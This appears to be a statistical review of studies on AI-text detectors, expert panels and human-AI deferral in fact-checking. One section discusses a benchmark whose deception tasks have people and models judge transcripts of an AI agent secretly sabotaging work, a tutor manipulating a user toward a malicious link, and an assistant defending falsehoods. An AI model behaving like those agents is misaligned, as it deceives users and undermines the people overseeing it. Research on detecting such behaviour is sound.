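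Part of Originality.ai's loss comes from using one threshold for every genre, whereas the AUCs compare texts within a genre. Its best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so a single strict threshold misses many AI-written novels that the detector scored above human-written ones.

As with mammograms, a threshold may not carry over to new cases. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh, the detectors' ranking of texts held for new human writing, but two of them flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human test passages at the default setting. The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

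Russell and colleagues write that they can't easily set a false positive rate for human readers. But their readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and those ratings could produce an ROC curve, as they do for mammogram readers. With only 150 human-written articles, though, one false positive is a rate of 0.67%, so the curve would have no points between zero and 0.67%.

### Detectors in 2026

Both the detectors and the models have changed since that study. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages that 99 authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as AI-written, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 from fiction. All three detectors caught nearly every AI passage written from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of the AI passages that imitated a particular author.

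The largest recent comparison is *Frontier models need only one text* by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026). They asked general-purpose language models who had written each of 36,427 documents, and compared the answers with those of trained detectors. Of 9,687 English texts trusted to be human-written, the trained detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. When Russell and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a detector earlier, the version that caught the most AI articles caught 78% of them and flagged 10.7% of human articles. The two studies used different texts, but that probably does not explain such a large improvement.

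One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker. Desai and colleagues say that errors were too rare to rank the systems. They also left non-English texts out of the false positive figures because they suspected that some involved machine translation.

Researchers disagree about how to label human writing that a model has edited. Desai and colleagues count it as AI prose however light the edit. Pangram does so only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues left these texts out of Pangram's score. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) treats flags on lightly edited abstracts as a false-positive risk. Pangram flagged 64% of edited abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Those flags would be correct detections under Desai and colleagues' definition.

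### What zero false alarms can show

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, found no false alarms and reported a "zero false positive rate". A detector with a low but real error rate could easily produce the same result. If the true rate is u, the chance of no false alarms in n independent texts is (1 − u)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of this is

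u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the upper 95% limit. For 150 human articles, it is 2.0%.

| Who raised no false alarms | Human texts | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts, Russell and colleagues | 150 | 2.0% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 1.5% |
| Pangram and GPTZero, Epoch AI | 495 | 0.6% |
| Pangram with its threshold at 0.5, Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0.15% |
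| Pangram 4.1, Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0.03% |

The panel's true false positive rate could therefore be twenty times that of a detector with a 0.1% rate, or it could be lower than the detector's. The panel's zero errors are not enough to show which of the two wrongly flags fewer people.

Even these limits assume that the texts are independent and that the reviewers were not chosen for their results on those texts. The researchers had selected their experts partly by their scores on the first batch. Excluding that batch's 30 human-written articles leaves 120 and raises the limit to 2.5%. Epoch AI used five passages from each author. If a detector always classifies an author's passages the same way, the sample is effectively 99 texts and the limit is 3%.

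A panel would have to judge about 3,000 human texts without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on its false alarm rate down to 0.1%, or about 4,700 with one false alarm. Ranking two reviewers takes more texts when their rates are close. A study would need roughly 1,100 human texts for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates of 1% and 0.1%, and about 47,000 for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

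Each expert read about ten articles an hour and cost $2.82 per article. At those rates, five experts would each need about 300 hours to read 3,000 human-written texts, and would cost about $42,000 in total.

A detector can check many texts quickly, but its claimed false positive rate needs as much evidence as a human reviewer's. Jabarian and Imas include a cap of 0.01%, but with 1,992 human passages, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.05%. Pangram and Originality.ai each had one false alarm at that setting, which is five times the cap. In their 2025 study, Russell and colleagues used 40 human articles to set another detector's threshold at a 5% false positive rate, so the threshold depended on about two articles.

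### One reader, a panel and a detector

The five experts wrongly flagged human articles as AI-written in 42 of 750 judgements (5.6%). No human article was flagged by more than two experts, so the majority vote classified them all correctly. If the experts made mistakes independently at their individual rates, three or more would wrongly flag the same article for only about 0.11% of human articles, which is close to the error rate of a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate.

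Assuming that experts make errors independently is a strong assumption at such low rates. Suppose 1% of human articles are so formulaic that each expert flags them 80% of the time. A majority would flag 94% of these, which gives the panel a false positive rate of at least 0.94%. A sample of 150 human articles would still have about a one-in-four chance of producing no false alarms from such formulaic articles.

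Early detectors often made the same mistakes as one another. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a test of seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that two detectors also tend to recognise the same AI-written texts easily, so treating their verdicts as separate evidence would be double-counting.

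A panel's rates also depend on how many votes it takes to flag a text. In the essay test, all seven detectors flagged 20% of the essays, and at least one flagged 98%. The study of expert readers reports the panel's rates only for a rule of three votes out of five. If one vote had been enough, the panel would have flagged between 25 and 42 of the 150 human-written articles.

Voting also works only if the individual readers have some skill. A majority vote of five independent readers with the non-experts' rates would flag about 62% of AI-written articles and 54% of human-written ones.

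The panel's result doesn't apply to a teacher who decides alone. The five experts' individual false positive rates ranged from 1.3% to 12%, so even a teacher as good as they are could fall anywhere in that range. A study should therefore report both rates for each reader, so that a school can see what one person achieves and how much people differ. It should report the panel's rates with the panel's size and voting rule, because five readings cost five times as much as one. For the detector, it should report the rates with the version, the threshold and the number of human texts tested. If the study combines readers' votes, it should also test a combination of detectors, since otherwise only the human side benefits from pooling.

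## Fact-checkers on the claims an AI rater is unsure about

In the tests of AI-written text, people and detectors judged the same articles, but under deferral, people judge only the cases a classifier is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried deferral at Google DeepMind for checking whether sentences written by a language model are true.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's language model, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label. The classifier, or AI rater, was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

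Jain and colleagues ran the AI rater 50 times on every sentence. On average, about 33 of these runs passed an automatic format check. The AI's answer was the most common verdict among the runs that passed, and the AI's confidence was the share of them that gave that verdict, which could range from 0.5 to 1. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

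The researchers recruited 475 reviewers online and screened them for general competence, but not for skill at fact-checking. The reviewers could search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, which the researchers combined by majority vote.

| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with confidence of 0.62 or less | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
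| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |

(The last column follows from the other two. An appendix to the paper gives the human majority as 84.7% overall instead of 80.6%, which would cut the AI's lead from seven points to three.)

### The arithmetic of deferral

If people decide the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI decides the rest, then

combined accuracy = AI's overall accuracy + share deferred × (people's accuracy on deferred cases − AI's accuracy on them)

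= 87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%.

The AI was right about 169 of the 280 sentences, and the human majority was right about 200. Those 30 or so extra correct answers account for the whole gain of 1.6 percentage points across the 1,918 sentences.

Deferral also can't fix all of the AI's errors, because about 125 of the about 236 errors were on sentences above the confidence threshold, which are not deferred. Even if reviewers got all 280 deferred sentences right, the combined accuracy would rise only to 93.5%.

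The 280 sentences took about 1,540 ratings. Raters completed about 25 an hour, so each additional correct answer cost roughly two hours of work.

### Why people's accuracy fell less

As in the invented batch of 1,000 cases, the AI did worse on the deferred sentences mostly because Jain and colleagues chose sentences on which its confidence was low. A calibrated AI with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.62 is right about 50% to 62% of the time. If the researchers had instead chosen the sentences on which the human raters were most evenly split, the selection would have lowered people's score, and the AI might well have scored higher than they did.

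The fall in people's accuracy is more informative. They were 11 points less accurate on the deferred sentences than on the others, while the AI was 32 points less accurate. People's accuracy would have stayed at about 82% if they had been unaffected by what made the sentences hard for the AI, and dropped to about 61% if they had made the same mistakes as the AI. It was actually 71%, halfway between, which is what we would see if half of the sentences were hard for everyone and half were hard only for the AI, perhaps because its searches had returned poor results. Other mixtures would fit too.

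So people and the AI didn't always fail on the same sentences, which is enough for deferral to work. A second opinion from another AI system that fails for different reasons might also beat 60.5%, so a company should try one on the same sentences before deciding whether to pay for human raters.

The 71.3% would be unimpressive if about seven in ten of the deferred sentences were accurate, because answering "accurate" every time would do almost as well.

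### Choosing the threshold on the same data

The threshold of 0.62 was one of a few that gave the highest combined accuracy. Jain and colleagues had no separate data for choosing it, which they call a key limitation.

The hundred invented cases show the problem on a small scale. For a yes-or-no answer, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 both mean a confidence of 0.6, and a score of 0.2 means a confidence of 0.8. There are three possible rules for deferral:

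| Cases sent to the reviewer | Correct answers from classifier | Correct answers from reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| The 70 with a confidence of 0.6 | 24 | 47 | 71 |
| All 100 | 0 | 69 | 69 |

An analyst who picked the best rule from this table would report 71% accuracy. But the second rule beats the third by only two cases, and in another hundred cases the order could easily be different. The highest of several uncertain results is likely to be partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate how well the rule will do on new cases.

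For the DeepMind data, the gain of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 0.6, if people's errors on the deferred sentences are independent of the AI's. If deferral had no real benefit and the researchers tried ten thresholds with independent results, the best result would still show an average gain of about 0.9 points. In practice, the bias from choosing the best threshold is much smaller, because mostly the same sentences are deferred at neighbouring thresholds, which makes the results similar. Deferral also beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74. The paper's p-value of .012 is not adjusted for the choice of threshold, but the benefit is probably real, though somewhat smaller than reported.

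In a later round, Jain and colleagues collected new ratings of the same sentences, and deferral at 0.62 gave a combined accuracy of 90.3%. The new ratings remove any luck in the first set of human ratings, but not in the AI's answers, which were the same as before. To deal with both, the researchers could choose the threshold on half of the sentences, measure the gain on the other half, and then swap the halves.

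### How the researchers marked the answers

Raters could answer "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported" or "disputed", or say that the sentence needed no checking. Jain and colleagues counted every answer except "accurate" as "inaccurate", along with ties between raters. A rater who found no source for a true sentence and answered "unsupported" was therefore marked wrong, even if she had described her search correctly.

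The researchers counted a human rater's "can't confidently assess" as wrong whatever the reference label. The AI had no such option, and they discarded its badly formatted runs instead of counting them as errors. This puts people at a disadvantage, because a forced guess would be right about half the time. The effect is probably largest on hard sentences, where people have more reason to hesitate.

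On the other hand, the reference labels may favour people, as with the chest X-rays, because other people supplied them. The raters also rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale, but the researchers left these ratings out of their analysis. The ratings could have shown whether people knew which of their answers to trust.

### Showing raters the AI's evidence or its verdict

The AI had already searched the web for each sentence, so Jain and colleagues tested whether its work could help the raters. They divided a pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Three of the ten groups show the pattern. The figures are for single raters on the 280 deferred sentences.

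| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

People who saw the AI's verdicts tended to follow them. That raised their accuracy by 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. The AI is right on only 60% of the sentences deferred to people, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Following the verdicts would do little harm on sentences where the AI is right 92% of the time. An assistant that works well on a whole data set may therefore be a poor choice for deferred cases.

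Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Of the nine kinds of help, only this one led to significantly higher accuracy than no help (p = .023). But if none of the nine had any effect, at least one of the nine comparisons would still give a result that strong about one time in five. People who saw two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.

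Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only version with a larger group to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right about 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the 89.3% came from the first round of the study and the 91.3% from a later round open to everyone who had already taken part. In that later round, single raters with the AI's evidence scored 75.1% on the deferred sentences. In a third round, practised raters without help scored 74.1%, so practice may explain much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

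### What changed with practice

Between the first and third rounds, the accuracy of a single rater without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Some of this may reflect who kept coming back, since better raters may have been more willing to continue. In the third round, the AI's help made little difference or did harm:

| What raters saw in the third round | Combined accuracy with deferral |
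|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

On the sentences the AI was unsure about, individual raters who saw all of its assistance were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw none (74.1%). Skilled raters have more correct answers to lose by following a wrong AI verdict. A company that tested an AI assistant on new raters and kept using it for years could therefore lower their accuracy without noticing as they became more skilled.

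### The value of sending each score to a person

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found a way to set the threshold and test it on new people. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its scores.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They saw the AI's score for each one and could look things up. The researchers then estimated V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see a score of x. If the AI decides alone, its accuracy at that score is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The value of asking a person is the difference:

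value of asking at score x = V(x) − max(x, 1 − x).

| AI's score | Person who sees the score | AI alone | Value of asking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | −3 |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% | +12 |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | +7 |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | −2 |

Human review had positive value for statements with scores between 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy was to send those to people and let the AI decide the rest. Overall, people who saw the scores were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but these averages don't show that each did better on different statements.

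If we assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, we can also use V(x) to predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried. For example, if the AI hides its scores on the deferred statements, people know only that 57% of these are true, and their predicted accuracy is V(0.57), or 64%.

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants worked under several arrangements:

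| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with scores | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with only three levels of score | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide uncertain statements, without scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide uncertain statements, with scores | 75.1% | 74.9% |

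Deferral with scores was 1.6 points better than the AI alone, the same gain as in the DeepMind study. But Agarwal and colleagues deferred about 45% of the statements and gained an average of 3.5 points on them, whereas the DeepMind researchers deferred 15% and gained 11 points. Agarwal and colleagues also used one person per statement instead of a panel. These gains are modest, and there was almost no gain in a broader test on nine difficult tasks.

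When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its score on the rest made no significant difference to accuracy (0.2 points, p = .44). An organisation could therefore withhold the score on those remaining cases to keep its reviewers' judgements independent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The prediction was too low for people who decided everything without scores. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also a little easier for people. This overlap in difficulty is stronger in the DeepMind figures.

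### Reduced effort and better AI

People also worked less hard when they saw the AI's scores. The share of statements for which they used outside sources fell from 69% to 63%, and the share for which they clicked a search link fell from 42% to 37%. They spent about 45 seconds on a statement instead of 48. These are reductions of 8% to 11%. (The DeepMind raters took longer with every kind of help, but they had quotations and arguments to read, not just a number.)

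The drop in effort was largest when the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the drop did little harm to the evidence people gathered themselves. Using only that evidence, people would have been right 0.1 points less often overall and 2.7 points less often on statements with a score below 0.25. Accuracy did not measurably fall on statements with middling scores, which are the ones that deferral sends to people.

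A larger problem was that people trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised the accuracy of people who saw the scores by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI's score would have raised it by only 0.1.

Agarwal and colleagues also used V(x) to predict what would happen with a much better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly with web search. The best policy would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but the combined accuracy would be only about 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI's alone.

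Even that estimate may be optimistic, because it assumes that people who see a score of 0.5 from the new model will be right as often as those who saw 0.5 from the old one. A statement that still scores near 0.5 with a stronger model that has web access is probably harder for people too. The reference labels also become a problem at this level. When the researchers checked 20 statements on which the new model disagreed with the label, they found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

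### Two independent judgements and a tie-breaker

Deferral relies on the AI's confidence to identify its likely mistakes. Another approach is to have a person judge every case without seeing the AI's answer, and to look for disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule of this kind in *Beyond AI advice*. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also judging independently.

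They compared this rule with the usual practice, in which one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Their ten data sets contained more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). However, nobody used the rule in practice; the researchers calculated its results by pairing judgements that people had already made.

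The difference came from the third or so of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | Share of all cases | Correct final answer with AI advice | Correct final answer with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend. In every 100 cases, they got about eight more right where the AI had been right and about four fewer where it had been wrong. Advice therefore protected better against the AI's mistakes, but tie-breaking got more cases right overall because the AI was right more often than not.

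For yes-or-no questions, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote of two people and the AI, with the second person consulted only when her vote can matter. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, its accuracy is

a × [1 − (1 − h)²] + (1 − a) × h².

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy when

[h ÷ (1 − h)]² > a ÷ (1 − a).

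If two people are each right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right when they agree are 9 to 1, so they can improve on any AI that is less than 90% accurate. In practice the limit is lower, because errors aren't independent. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 53% of cases.

The formula also shows when the rule fails. In one data set, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI. If their errors were independent, the rule would be right about 70% of the time, far less often than the AI alone. On this task, some groups who saw the AI's prediction with extra information, such as its accuracy, also did better than the rule. The rule also did worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of reviewers.

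The comparison with advice isn't quite fair, because the rule needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the extra work, but the second person may also account for some of the accuracy. A fairer test would add a second advised reviewer in the same share of cases.

### Recording the reviewer's answer first

Once a reviewer has seen the AI's answer, her own answer no longer shows how she would have judged the claim alone. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people who decided every case were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's scores and 68.9% without them. The AI was right 73.3% of the time, so an organisation that measured its reviewers only with the AI's scores would conclude that they were nearly as accurate as the AI, when some of their accuracy came from it.

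A company can also underestimate what its raters know if it tests them only after they have seen the AI's reasoning and verdicts. On the deferred sentences that the AI got wrong, DeepMind's raters were right 61.5% of the time when they worked alone, but only about 45% of the time after seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The company couldn't recover the missing knowledge by analysing their answers, because when a rater and the AI both call a sentence accurate, it can't tell from the record whether the rater checked the sentence or took the AI's word.

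A reviewer can give her own answer first and revise it after seeing the AI's, but once she has seen the AI's answer, she can't give an independent one. In five of the data sets Berger and colleagues used, the same people had judged the same cases first without advice and then with it. An analyst can use both sets of answers to work out how accurate the reviewer is alone, how often she accepts correct advice, and how often she gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.

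Asking for two answers takes longer, so an organisation might do it only for a random sample of deferred cases. It should repeat the exercise from time to time, because reviewers can improve with practice.

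## Lay raters and an AI model on nine difficult tasks

In the DeepMind fact-checking study, letting people decide the cases the AI was unsure about raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on a much wider range of tasks, and accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

The study used 1,886 questions from nine sources. GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Its verdict was its most common answer. Its confidence in that verdict was the average it stated when giving that answer, adjusted to match how often it was right on a separate set of questions. About 420 people recruited online answered the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They could search the web and use other AI tools, provided they didn't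 rely on AI alone. The human verdict on each question was the majority answer of three people.

On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the AI was right 98.3% of the time and people 81.7%. That left people almost nothing to correct, so Xu and colleagues dropped the set from the tests of combined judgement. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and tested the results on the other 952.

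| Task | Questions | People | AI | Combination | AI errors | AI errors that people got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 24 | 11 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 35 | 16 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 89 | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 28 | 9 |
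| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 71 | 5 |
| Hidden Agenda (a tutor manipulating a user) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 11 | 7 |
| SHADE-Arena (an AI agent's secret sabotage) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 27 | 14 |
| Web of Lies (an assistant defending falsehoods) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 11 | 7 |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 296 | 85 |

(The last two columns follow from the published percentages.)

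People did better than the AI only on Hidden Agenda, where they were right about 50 of the 60 conversations and the AI about 49.

The last three tasks are about deception, and each asks whether an AI assistant's behaviour is suspicious. In SHADE-Arena, the correct answer was yes for 67% of the transcripts, so always answering yes would have been more accurate than both the people and the AI. The labels may explain some of the poor results. An agent that finished its official task but not its sabotage counted as innocent, so a reviewer who flagged the failed attempt would have been marked wrong.

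### Why the combination gained so little

The combination used the human verdict when the AI's confidence was below one threshold and people's confidence was above another. Otherwise it used the AI's. Its possible gain depends on how often each side was right when the other was wrong:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 390 | 85 |
| People wrong | 266 | 211 |

A perfect router would choose the correct verdict whenever either the people or the AI gave it, and would get 390 + 266 + 85 = 741 questions right, or 77.8%. The 85 questions that only people got right, 8.9% of the total, are the most that any router could add to the AI's score.

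The actual combination gave people only 9 of those 85 questions. Its net gain was four correct answers, so it must also have replaced five correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

It is hard for a router to find more of the 85 questions where people were right and the model was wrong, because these make up only 24% of the 351 questions on which people and the model disagreed about correctness. Sending one of the 351 to people helps only if the router has evidence that more than triples the odds in their favour, from 85:266 to above 1:1.

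The AI's confidence didn't provide evidence that strong. It averaged 0.77 on questions that only the AI got right and 0.65 on those that only people got right. It was lowest, at 0.52, on questions that both got wrong, where using the human verdict wouldn't have helped. Even the best single confidence threshold, chosen using the test questions themselves, would have gained only 0.6 points.

### The ceiling set by perfect routing

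Perfect routing gives an upper limit that a real router may be unable to approach. In the invented set, the classifier with its threshold at 0.6 gets 66 cases right, and the reviewer gets 19 of the other 34 right, so a perfect router would get 85 right. The best rule that uses her flags and the classifier's scores gets only 71 right, because the flags and scores don't identify the rest of her 19 corrections.

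The limit also includes lucky guesses. If the invented reviewer decided by tossing a coin, she would still be right on about half of the 34 cases the classifier got wrong, and perfect routing would reach about 83.

Perfect routing would add 21.9 points on SHADE-Arena, the largest possible gain of any task. But people correctly judged only 14 of the 27 cases the AI got wrong there, and coin flips would be expected to get 13 or 14. Across all three deception tasks, people correctly judged 28 of the AI's 49 errors, compared with an expected 24 or 25 for coin flips. These counts are weak evidence that people know something the AI doesn't, though Xu and colleagues consider deception detection especially promising for human-AI combinations.

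A low limit is more informative. On Humanity's Last Exam, the raters corrected only 5 of the AI's 71 errors, so routing questions to them could not have helped much, however the questions were chosen.

### Confidence that carries no signal

AUC can also measure how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the benchmark, the best confidence measure had an AUC of 0.81. Some of that came from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help a router choose between questions within a task. For the three deception tasks, Xu and colleagues tried 39 measures, including how often the 20 answers agreed and how confident the AI said it was. None had an AUC above 0.523, so a router that used them would have done about as well choosing conversations at random. Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the confidence scores without ranking right answers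 above wrong ones.

The deception result comes from 306 conversations, and the AI got about 71 of them wrong. With so few errors, an AUC of 0.50 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.58. Pooling the three tasks may also have hidden a signal within each. If the AI is more confident on SHADE-Arena than on an easier task, the pooled AUC falls even if its confidence predicts its accuracy within each. In the separate charts for each task, the AI tended to be right more often when it was more confident.

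A router could instead use the content of a case. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. But the test set contained only 13 conversations on which exactly one side was right, and Xu and colleagues found the pattern by reading conversations whose answers they already knew, so they would need new conversations to test it.

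### When the AI was unsure

Xu and colleagues looked separately at the questions on which the AI was least confident. They took the lowest tenth from each task, or the lowest fifth for BIG-Bench, which gave 122 test questions.

| | Single human answers | Majority of three people |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Best combination, with unaided people | 39.3% | 41.8% |
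| Perfect routing, with unaided people | 49.7% | 53.3% |

Although the AI was unsure about these questions, it was right more often than people. The 28.4% figure makes people look worse than they were as a group, because it compares one person's answer with the AI's most common answer out of 20. The majority answer from three people was nearly as accurate as the AI, with 43 questions right to the AI's 46. But there was no sign that people were better where the AI was unsure, as they had been in the fact-checking study.

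These questions were mostly hard for both people and the AI. Single human answers were right 19.3% of the time on the 76 questions the AI got wrong and 43.5% of the time on the 46 it got right. On Humanity's Last Exam, neither the AI nor the human majority answered any of the 11 selected questions correctly.

Combining human and AI answers could still do better than using either alone, because the human majority and the AI didn't always fail on the same questions. The majority was right about 19 questions that the AI got wrong, and the AI was right about 22 that the majority got wrong. A router does better than the AI alone if it gains more of the 19 than it loses of the 22. The best router got 51 questions right, five more than the AI alone. Three of those five came from FACTS Search, the task most like fact-checking, and two from GPQA. The researchers tried several routing rules on the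 same 122 questions and reported the best, so some of the gain is probably luck.

In a statistical model of single answers, the combinations were significantly more accurate than either people or the AI alone (p < .001). With majority votes, no difference was significant. One reason is that there were 366 single answers but only 122 majority votes. Voting also made people more accurate, so the AI had less room to improve on them.

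Neither reason explains the significant advantage over the AI alone. The accuracies of 39.3% and 37.7% imply an odds ratio of about 1.07, but the statistical model gave 2.62. That figure may be for a different routing rule, whose accuracy on single answers the paper doesn't list. The model also seems to have counted the AI's one verdict on each question three times, once for each human answer, which would make the evidence look stronger than it was. The majority-vote result is therefore safer to rely on.

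Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised the accuracy of single answers from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong (p = .21). Xu and colleagues take this difference as evidence that people relied too much on the AI. People did accept its suggestions 61% of the time when its own answer was wrong. However, the 12-point difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance.

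The researchers also had the AI break each question into smaller ones, get people's help with the parts it was unsure about, and then put together a final answer. This failed on all 17 deception conversations in the low-confidence set because the AI's questions were about the topic of the conversation instead of the assistant's behaviour. In one case, a tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, and the AI produced ten questions about gardening.

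### Four questions out of 952

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance, known as its power, of finding a significant result if an effect of this size were real. A test at the usual 5% level gives a significant result 5% of the time even when there is no effect.

The figure of 5.4% matches a calculation that treats the combination and the AI as if they had answered two unrelated sets of 952 questions. The standard error of the difference between them would then be

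√(2 × 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 952) = 2.1 percentage points.

But they answered the same questions, and on nearly all of them the combination simply used the AI's answer. A paired test, such as McNemar's test, counts only the questions on which one was right and the other wrong. There were 14 of these, nine gains and five losses, so the standard error is

√(9 + 5) ÷ 952 = 0.39 percentage points.

If deferral made no difference, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and nine or more would be gains about 21% of the time. Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.42, so the paired test also provides no clear evidence of a gain.

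The paired calculation gives a much narrower 95% interval than the unpaired one, from a loss of about 0.35 points to a gain of about 1.2. The true gain was therefore probably smaller than the 1.6 points in the fact-checking study. The unpaired interval is too wide to support this conclusion, since it extends more than four points either side of the result.

To plan a larger study, let g be the share of questions on which the combination corrects the AI and l the share on which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of questions needed is about

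7.85 × (g + l) ÷ (g − l)².

With g = 9/952 and l = 5/952, that is about 6,500 questions. An unpaired design would need about 190,000 questions for each side. Both estimates assume the true ratio of gains to losses is nine to five, but 14 questions are too few to establish that.

Xu and colleagues calculated that 1,500 questions would give a 90% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one in the fact-checking study, and they had 1,586 after dropping SimpleQA. But they set aside 40% of them for choosing thresholds, and the gain was a quarter of the size they had planned for.

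A larger study would not need human answers to all 6,500 questions. The combinations used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of them, and human answers to those questions can't affect the comparison. If the rule depends only on the AI's confidence, researchers can apply it first and then collect answers to the few hundred questions it sends to people. They would still need some human answers to the other questions to learn which AI errors the rule missed.

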